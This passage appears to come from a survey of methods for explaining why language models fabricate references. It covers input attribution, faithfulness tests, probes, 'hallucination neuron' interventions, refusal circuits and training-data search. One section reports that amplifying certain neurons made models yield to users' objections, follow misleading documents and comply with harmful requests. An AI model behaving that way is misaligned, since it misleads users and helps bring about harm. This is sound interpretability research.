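Many commercial services return text without its probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, developed a method called MExGen that works with text alone:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Drop one or a few sentences at a time and let the model write a new answer.
3. Turn each new answer into a number by measuring its similarity to the original answer. One such measure is BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words. If probabilities are available, use the average log probability of the original tokens instead.
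4. Compute a score for each sentence, using leave-one-out, a version of LIME or a version of Shapley values. To save runs, the LIME version drops only a few sentences at once, and the Shapley version considers only combinations of neighboring sentences.
5. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and repeat.

Similarity to the original answer can be a poor measure of what the user wants to know. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" and the answer "She was born and raised in Houston". Dropping "and raised" from the source changes the answer to "She was born in Houston". This answers the question equally well, but its similarity to the original is only 0.4.

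The 2024 version of the MExGen paper compares MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in a popular SHAP program. The test deletes up to 20% of the input, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and measures how much the output changes on average. On news summaries by DistilBart, a small model, the LIME version of MExGen scored 14.7 and 13.5 on two datasets, against 10.7 and 9.7 for PartitionSHAP. Its lead was smaller with the larger Flan-UL2, where it scored 21.3 and 31.7 against 20.0 and 30.7.

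Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine learning practitioners. Significantly more of them thought explanations based on BERTScore reflected the model better than those based on log probabilities. In the deletion tests, however, log probabilities performed well on every measure of change the researchers used, and the researchers recommended using log probabilities where available. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

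FeatureSHAP, a method for models that write or summarize code, also compares answers (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*). It first divides the prompt into meaningful parts, such as the task description and each requirement. It then runs the model on different combinations of parts, compares each output with the original output, and computes Shapley values from the similarities.

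Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP's fidelity by adding irrelevant parts to prompts and keeping only the additions that left the output unchanged. A good method should score these parts near zero. FeatureSHAP consistently did so, and it outperformed random scores, scores assigned by a language model, and methods that score single tokens. It also needed much less computation than the token methods, since a prompt has far fewer parts than tokens.

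This test is useful because the correct answer is known in advance, but it checks only whether a method ignores irrelevant text, not whether it divides credit correctly among the parts that matter. Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 professionals who regularly use language models for programming. The respondents found the explanations meaningful and said that the explanations increased their confidence and helped them make decisions. This is good evidence that people find the explanations useful, but weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

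### Influence through earlier sentences

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address the indirect influence that ContextCite can miss. Their method, CAGE, adds a second stage to any method that can score the input for one generation step:

1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence in both the prompt and the answer.
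2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their total so that they add up to one.
3. Treat the scores as links in a graph, and pass the credit that each generated sentence receives back to the sentences that influenced it, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

Suppose "He was born in 1990" gets 90% of its influence from the document sentence that gives the birth year and 10% from another document sentence. "He is 34 years old" gets 80% from "He was born in 1990" and 10% directly from each of the two document sentences. The birth-year sentence then receives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the credit for the man's age, and the other sentence receives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Without the second stage, both would receive 0.1.

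With A as the table of direct influences and I as the identity matrix, the general formula is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹.

This adds up the influence along every path through the graph, and Y contains the total influence of each sentence on each later one.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured the fraction of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest improvement was from 0.196 to 0.458. CAGE also did better in all 80 deletion tests in the paper's main tables, though some of the differences were tiny.

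The best result on the arithmetic problems was only 0.635. The measure assumes that the model relies about equally on every sentence a person would need, which may not be true. Results also varied greatly between models. Integrated Gradients, without CAGE, scored 0.551 on the smaller of two Llama models and 0.160 on the larger one.

CAGE can mislead readers about fabricated references because the credit it assigns must always add up to one. If the raw scores for two source sentences are 0.01 and 0.03, and nothing else has a positive score, CAGE turns them into 25% and 75%. The two sentences then seem to explain the reference, although they had almost no effect on it. Readers would have to check the raw scores to see that the documents did not supply the reference.

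Removing negative scores also hides any sentence that made the reference less likely. Walker and Ewetz removed these scores because passing them through the graph produced unstable results.

### Adding second-order effects

Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes at a given point, so they can miss the effect of a larger change in the input. The gradient of f(x) = x² is zero at x = 0, yet moving x to 1 changes the output by 1. The second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes, is not zero there, so it reveals that the output depends on x. For a function with many inputs, the table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

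Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements for each input token:

1. Follow attention through the model's layers to estimate how much information flows from the input token to the token they want to explain. These values, M, add up to one.
2. Estimate the second-order effect, S, of small changes to the input token's numerical representation. The full Hessian is too large to compute, so they estimate the relevant part with random vectors.
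3. Mask the input token and measure how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens change. This is I, calculated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The score is M × (βS + γI), where β and γ are the weights on S and I. A token with no estimated flow to the output therefore scores zero, even if masking it greatly changes the output.

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a scientific passage that answers a question. For example, a protagonist returns to a village, and then a sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves. A good method should give more credit to the scientific passage than to the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, while the next best method, ReAgent, scored between 3.35 and 3.78. ContextCite scored slightly below zero.

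These numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines the result as the credit for relevant tokens in the scientific passage minus the credit for tokens in the story, after scaling all the credit to add up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result should not exceed 1. The researchers may have rescaled the results or used a different formula. The ranking could still be right, but the size of HETA's lead means little without an explanation.

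ContextCite's low score also conflicts with its strong results in its own tests. But the tests differ, because ContextCite is designed to predict what happens when text is removed, while the HETA test checks whether credit falls on words that two AI systems marked as relevant. A model may be able to state that photosynthesis occurs in leaves without the passage, and ContextCite would then be right to give the passage little credit.

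### Does deletion produce a fair test?

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. The appendix to *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" appears to mean John. Deleting single words also produces unnatural text, the problem Hase and colleagues raised for classifiers.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered movie review sentences are unusual for a language model. They counted an altered sentence as unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. Replacing important words with an "unknown" token made more than 97% of sentences unusual for a general-purpose version of Gemma-2b, but fewer than 2% for a version trained for the task.

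Their alternative is to replace words with other words that fit:

1. Train a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result matches a chosen label, such as "negative".
2. Use an attribution method to find the 10% of words that most influenced the first model's prediction, and mask them.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the first model changes its prediction to its second choice.
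4. If the prediction does not change, mask another 10%, up to half of the text.

The fewer words the editor has to replace, the more faithful the method. With most editors, few of the rewritten sentences were unusual. The table shows the average percentage of words masked for the specially trained version of Gemma, using one of the editors:

| Method | Movie review sentences | Full movie reviews | News topics |
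|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Kernel SHAP (a standard way to estimate Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients did no better than random choice, despite their mathematical guarantees. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps to approximate the path in Integrated Gradients, so it might do better with more steps. No method did much better than random choice on news topics.

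The test also requires a clear alternative answer, which a fabricated reference lacks. Someone would have to choose an alternative for the Lindqvist paper and then train an editor to rewrite requests accordingly.

Another response to the objection is to remove words at random according to their scores, so that a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in two popular tests of this kind. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words, so the output changes less and the method looks better. On movie reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores therefore scored higher than Integrated Gradients, 0.132 to 0.089, on the test of whether the highest-scoring words are enough to preserve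 the output.

This matters for HETA, because Pramanik and colleagues used versions of the same two tests to measure its faithfulness.

Huang and Chan correct the flaw by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of words on average, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70%. They then compared eight methods with random scores on two models and five datasets, two of which require free text.

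In the corrected test of whether the highest-scoring words are enough, all eight methods beat random scores on average, but generally only when more than half the words remained. No method was clearly best. In the test of removing important words, three methods did worse than random on one model. On the other model, two different methods did worse and Integrated Gradients tied with random. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models. But on one of the free-text datasets, which asks why characters in stories acted as they did, it barely beat random, by 0.649 to 0.622 and 0.593 to 0.592.

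The choice of test therefore affects which method looks best, and a method that works on one model may fail on another. Anyone relying on a score should check it on the model and task in question. This is fairly easy for ContextCite, because users can set aside some of the random deletions and test whether the scores predict their effects.

### Writing from memory

Context attribution is most useful when the documents could have supplied the reference, for example when a model cites one uploaded paper but takes the author's name from another. It could also help find citations like those Abbas and colleagues studied, where a model cites a real passage for a claim it took from memory. If the passage gets a score near zero and no other passage repeats the information, the model probably did not use the passage. Grok 4 built fabricated references from example papers in its prompt, and context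 attribution might have identified which papers the model combined.

The user also needs to know when the system added the reference. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) describes systems that write an answer first and attach citations in a second pass. An attribution for the original answer would not explain those citations.

In closed-book generation, there are no documents to remove, so these methods can explain much less. One can still score parts of the request, as FeatureSHAP does for code. If the request included "cite only real papers", a very low score for that instruction would suggest that it made little difference to the answer. CAGE could trace the "2017" in the DOI back to the year, and then to whatever in the request influenced that year.

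None of the tests described here used fabricated references, so they do not show whether the scores for real and invented references differ.

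## Experiments inside the model: probes, neurons and circuits

Attribution methods change a model's input text and measure the effect on its output. In closed-book generation, a name like Lindqvist comes from the model's weights, so some researchers study the model's internal computation instead.

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, often dozens. At every layer the token has a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses. Each layer also contains thousands of neurons, which each compute one number and use it to change the activations.

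Researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in two main ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a title is fabricated. In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers need an intervention to show that the information affects the output.

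### Which fields go wrong

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used both on references. They first asked nine open models for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. The models produced about 12,000 references each, or 108,000 in all. Software looked up each reference in OpenAlex, a large database of papers, and a language model with web search rechecked those that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

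The table shows how often the models got each field right in lists of 15:

| Field | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| Title | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| Year | 21.5% | 40.6% |
| Journal or conference | 12.5% | 38.6% |
| DOI | 6.4% | 53.5% |
| Whole reference | 0.4% | 8.0% |

Authors were the weakest field for every model and every list length. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the best DOI figure, but oddly it got the DOI right more often than the title. Chen and colleagues suggest that it memorized an unusually large number of DOIs. Alternatively, because the lookup starts from the DOI, it may have counted DOIs belonging to other real papers as correct.

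The first two references in a list had fewer errors than the rest, and the error rate leveled off from the third onward. Longer lists were also less accurate. One model's share of correct titles fell from 57.1% in lists of five to 32.5% in lists of 15. This fits the suspicion that models keep listing references after they run out of papers they can recall. Citation style made almost no difference.

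These figures measure errors in fields, not fabricated references. An author list can be wrong because the model mixed up the coauthors of a real paper or because the paper does not exist, and the labels for the experiments below do not distinguish between the two cases.

### Reading errors from the activations

For the probes, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They fed finished references back into the model, with tags around each field, and recorded the activations for each field's tokens. They then trained a separate probe for each field and layer to tell wrong entries from correct ones, and tested the probes on topics left out of their training data.

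They report the results as AUC, the area under the curve (also written AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong entry a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a probe scores three wrong author lists 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong list scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct list, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

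In the main comparison, probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the reference field they were trained on. They scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields, so a probe that detects false author lists is nearly useless for detecting false titles. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately. When they repeated the comparison on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the degree of separation depends on the model.

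The poor transfer could also arise because probes rely on cues in the text itself, which is encoded in the activations and may be enough to predict many errors. In the *GhostCite* experiment, for example, references with recent dates were the most likely to be fabricated. A probe could therefore do well on years just by learning that recent ones are usually wrong, which would not help with surnames. This would fit the results for the year probe, which peaked at 0.830 in layer 2 and got worse in deeper layers. The author probe, however, peaked at 0.935 in layer 46, which is harder to explain by such a simple cue.

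A fair test would compare each probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Chen and colleagues did not make this comparison, but Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did for factual questions. The probes read the activations just before the model began its answer, while the classifiers saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On a set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise. On two other sets of questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B did better by 21 to 25 points. Some models therefore carry information about their own errors that is not obvious from the question, but a high probe score alone is poor evidence of it.

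Kazei's probes predict an error before the model answers, whereas Chen and colleagues' probes read activations from a finished reference. Their probes therefore can't show whether the model represented "Lindqvist" as doubtful before it wrote the name.

### A few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million

Chen and colleagues next looked for individual neurons associated with errors. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 27,648 of the relevant neurons in each of its 64 layers, or 1,769,472 in total. They measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output:

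contribution = size of the neuron's activation × length of its output weights / length of the layer's whole output.

A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and output weights of length 4, in a layer whose output has length 20, has a contribution of 0.5 × 4 / 20 = 0.1. For each reference, they averaged this contribution over the tokens of one field, such as the title.

They then narrowed down the neurons for each field in three steps:

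1. Fit a formula that predicts errors from the contributions, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero.
2. Repeat the fit on 20 random halves of the data, and keep only neurons that the formula selects in more than 60% of them.
3. Keep only neurons with positive weights, meaning that a larger contribution goes with more errors.

This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for journals or conferences, and 30 for DOIs. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels, no neuron passed, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the selection. The neurons, like the probes, could still be responding to surface cues in the text.

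### Turning the neurons up and down

To test whether the neurons cause errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied their activations by a fixed number while the model wrote new references. Multiplying by zero switches a neuron off, and multiplying by four amplifies it. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, in five trials. The table gives the accuracy of the field that each set of neurons belongs to:

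| Field | Unchanged | Switched off | Doubled | Fourfold | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Multiplying the 224 neurons by four cut correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. It also cut correct authors to 0%, years to 10.6%, journals and conferences to 8.2% and DOIs to 2.4%. Some of this is unavoidable, since a paper that does not exist has no correct authors or DOI. But these drops would also be expected if amplification simply damaged the model, although not completely, since the output stayed in the required format. The experiment had no control in which random neurons were amplified, so we can't tell whether multiplying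 any 224 neurons by four would have had a similar effect.

Switching neurons off is a better test, because damaging the model is unlikely to make its references more accurate. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, but nothing else improved by more than a point, and accuracy fell for years and for journals or conferences. With only about 100 references in each condition, the gains for titles and authors are each about one standard error if we treat the references as independent, so chance could easily have produced them.

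The results for other fields also weaken the claim that each field has its own neurons. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, and amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold raised it to 23.7%, the same as switching off the author neurons. If the 78 author neurons had a special role in false author lists, interventions on other fields' neurons should raise author accuracy less.

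Suppression looks better than the random control, by 22.9 points for titles, but much of that lead comes from the control's own drop of 16.4 points, which is surprisingly large for so few neurons. Across all fields, the comparison has a p-value of 0.062, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test treated each field as one observation and dropped one near-tie, leaving four. Four differences would all favor suppression by chance one time in 16, or 0.0625, so the test could not have given a lower p-value and is too small to settle the question.

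Chen and colleagues intervened on only one model and one field, computer science. Their experiment gives some evidence that these neurons affect references, but weak evidence that false titles or authors originate in them.

### Hallucination neurons in ordinary questions

The method for choosing these neurons builds on *H-Neurons*, in which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether hallucination neurons exist, what they influence and when they arise. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution on the words containing the answer, then fitted a formula that selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons.

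The selected neurons identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 70.1% to 83.6% accuracy, depending on the model. With random sets of the same number of neurons, accuracy was 56.1% to 68.4%. The selected neurons also identified wrong answers to biomedical questions, although the formula had been fitted only to trivia.

One test close to the case of an invented paper used questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". The classifier's accuracy was above 86% for four models but 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. The only honest response to such a question is to decline to answer or question the premise, so the classifier may partly have been distinguishing answers from refusals.

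To study the neurons' influence, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations by factors from zero to three. Amplifying them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. It also made them more likely to follow misleading documents, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result. If so, the neurons might help explain why a model supplies a reference when a user asks for one, but they would have little effect on what the reference contains.

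The neurons seem to arise in pretraining. Formulas fitted to the finished models still predicted errors in the versions that had only been pretrained, and later training changed most of these neurons relatively little. This agrees with the statistical argument that pretraining produces errors, but it does not establish that the neurons cause errors at that stage.

Later tests support the finding that some neurons predict errors better than they support the idea of a fixed set of hallucination neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the neuron selection on two models with four billion parameters. The selected neurons again predicted errors. On Gemma 3 4B, the AUC was 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for trivia and 0.628 for questions from web searches.

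Switching them off slightly reduced accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues take these statistically significant changes as support for a causal role, but removing a cause of hallucination should not make answers less accurate. Accuracy may have fallen because they counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more cautious would have scored lower.

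The selection of neurons was unstable. Of the 22 neurons chosen for Gemma across the three kinds of question, 19 were highly correlated with at least one neuron that the formula left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, a formula designed to use few neurons includes one of them more or less arbitrarily. Fitting the formula to different samples of the same data gave sets of neurons that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron was selected for all three kinds of question.

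This problem could affect the citation neurons too. Chen and colleagues guarded against it by repeating their selection and using a penalty that handles correlated neurons better. However, even a reliably selected neuron can have close substitutes elsewhere in the network, which might perform the same function when it is switched off.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) compared six domains in five models. Classifiers based on the neurons had an average AUC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. This drop resembles the gap between the fields of a reference, but the domains included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding flaws in code. A mistake in those tasks is a wrong label rather than an invented fact, so the poor transfer is weak evidence about whether hallucination has a common mechanism.

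### Recognizing a name

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, though they differ from the input features of attribution methods. An internal feature often corresponds to something recognizable, such as a place or a tone of voice.

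Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this technique to study how models respond to familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only for entities in one group.

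They found such features for both groups, and the same ones worked for all four kinds of entity. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affected the model's behavior. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of the 100 questions about each kind of entity. Removing that feature's influence from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the model normally declined to answer, but it made up an answer when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known-entity feature.

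The effect works partly through attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some parts of the model retrieve facts about an entity from the position of its name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these parts attend less to the name, even for entities the model had facts about.

In these interventions, the added pattern was about twice as large as the activations it was added to, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. An intervention this strong can show that a feature is able to cause refusals without showing how much the feature matters in normal use.

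*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram showing which internal features strengthen or weaken others as the model processes one prompt.

Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said that it could find no record of such a person. The graph suggests how this happened:

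1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers.

When Anthropic's researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave a reply like "Hypothetical".

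### A real researcher and the wrong paper

The same researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it answered that it could not name a paper with confidence.

Several "known answer" features were weakly active on the question about Karpathy. Suppressing them substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline to answer. The likely explanation is that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him.

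This is the most direct causal account of a false citation among these studies. It explains why the model gave a reference at all, which feature attribution handles badly. It explains the choice of title in less detail. Anthropic's researchers say only that a famous deep learning paper is a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher. The paper the model named is real, so this is a false attribution and not a fabricated reference.

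The account might also explain the nap reference, but that request names no researcher, so the model would have to recognize the topic instead. Sleep and memory are familiar subjects, and that familiarity might switch off the refusal even if the model could not recall a paper on naps and vocabulary. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers describe the features that suppress refusal as representing familiar topics as well as entities, but their tests used names rather than topics.

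They also found that activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and that most effects required very strong interventions. They infer that they had found only part of the mechanism. The method worked on the examples they present, but they mention many others where it did not.

### Declining too late

Later experiments on open models suggest that refusal is not the default everywhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They measured each model's inclination before it wrote anything:

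margin = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention.

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. Half the test questions were unanswerable, for example because a necessary document was missing. The margin was usually lower for these questions, but positive for 27% of them.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that determine the margin. They gave each part an adjustable setting from zero (off) to one (fully on), and tuned all the settings together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. About 5% of the parts in a typical model mattered. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

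Turning up the late parts reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the parts that promote answering made the models answer more often, which does not fit the account well. Nguyen and colleagues found that these parts also help to separate the two kinds of question, so removing them weakens that separation.

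Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore tends to decline unless recognition overrides that tendency, whereas these models tend to answer unless abstention does. The two accounts could both be correct, because developers train models to decline in different ways and the experiments used different questions. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results may not apply to a request for a paper on naps and vocabulary, which is answerable if such a paper exists.

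Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined questions about obscure facts from before that date, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, although about two thirds of its answers to those questions were wrong. The refusals seem to depend on cues such as a recent year, so a question about an old, little-known paper might not trigger one.

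Kazei could also steer the refusals. Pushing the activations in one direction made the model begin most of its wrong answers with the words of a refusal, but only about a third became actual refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing it to start with the same words, without changing the activations, worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore controls how the answer begins, not what the model can recall.

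Kazei searched for a small set of features that marked the wrong answers and found none. Kazei interprets this as the model answering these questions in its usual way, with a fact missing. These models were small, and the other experiments used open models of at most 70 billion parameters or the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the strongest models of late 2026 may work differently.

### Looking for something that is missing

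If a language model fabricates a reference through its ordinary writing process because it lacks a fact, an explanation has to identify the missing fact. One recent experiment suggests that attribution methods do this poorly, even when researchers apply them to a model's internal features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, worked with GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, then used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features. To check these shares, they changed one feature at a time and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

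A feature's share was only a rough guide to its measured effect. For the more complex of two probes, the correlation between their sizes was 0.28. SHAP also did not reliably predict whether a feature pushed the model toward "wonderful" or "awful". SHAP and two other attribution methods still agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

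In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, either an emotional clause added to a neutral sentence or the one emotional word deleted from a sentence. They then checked whether SHAP gave larger shares to the internal features that had changed than to others. The AUC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing. The language model's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, so the deletions had an effect that SHAP failed to locate.

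Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly rather than one feature a lot. SHAP's use of a baseline may also contribute. For the simpler probe, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in other sentences. Suppose a feature for praise has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.1, because most sentences contain no praise. If its activation is 3, its share is 2 × (3 − 0.1) = 5.8. After the deletion, its activation is 0 and its share is 2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.2, so the feature that explains the change now looks as unimportant as thousands that were never active.

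An explanation of the nap reference could fail in the same way. If the model invented the paper because it had no record of a real one, SHAP would divide the credit among the features that were active, perhaps those for sleep, vocabulary and citation format. These shares might be accurate, but the explanation would leave out the missing record because no feature represents it.

The comparison is limited because the experiment covers one small model, one layer and one simple task, and because deleting a word is different from never having learned a fact. Missing knowledge can also activate features, such as the "unknown name" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and attribution might detect these. But when the model gave its false answer about Karpathy's supposed paper, its "known answer" features were active.

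Xie and Al-Moubayed could compare each shortened sentence with the original, which still contained the word. An equivalent comparison for a fact that the model never learned would require a second model, trained on the same data plus the missing paper.

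## Searching the training data for the origin of a fabricated reference

A model that invents a reference must have learned its parts from the training data. Even if no training document contains the nap reference, "Lindqvist" could appear in hundreds of bibliographies, "vocabulary retention" in titles about language teaching, and the journal's name in other references.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on RFM analysis (a way of grouping customers by their buying habits), cited a nonexistent paper titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The journal it named is real, two of the four author surnames belong to researchers who wrote a 2007 paper together, and a real 2005 title also begins "RFM and CLV: Using". Niimi infers that the model merged several records. This is plausible, but Niimi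 compared the reference with published papers, not with GPT-4.1's training data.

### Supporting a statement and causing it

No document supports the nap reference, but many training documents may have helped cause it. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds documents that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training documents that influenced it, and argue that people often need both. Contributive methods can return documents whose content is unrelated to the answer. Someone tracing misinformation would want documents that both influenced the model and state the falsehood. For a fabricated reference, such a document exists only if the model copied a fabrication already in its training data.

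Papers on the subject do not always distinguish between finding the training documents behind a false passage and finding outside evidence that bears on it. *HART* (2026) describes its task as hallucination attribution, but its search retrieves outside evidence, not training documents.

### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches for exact matches. It works on OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. For one of these models, the data amount to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

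1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch may not continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 400 tokens keeps 20 stretches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
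4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The longest match for any part of the answer is therefore next to where that part would go in the list. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens.

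For the nap reference, the tool might highlight "vocabulary retention in adult learners" and list ten documents containing it. But the rule about full stops would probably break up even a correctly copied reference. Searching for the whole title would be more useful. If the search found nothing, the model probably did not copy the title, although the paper could still exist outside the training data.

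Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A model could have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of documents. Exact matching can also miss the source when the model has changed a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer passages of code with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. Invented author names would interrupt a match with a real reference in the same way.

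### Weighting one document more

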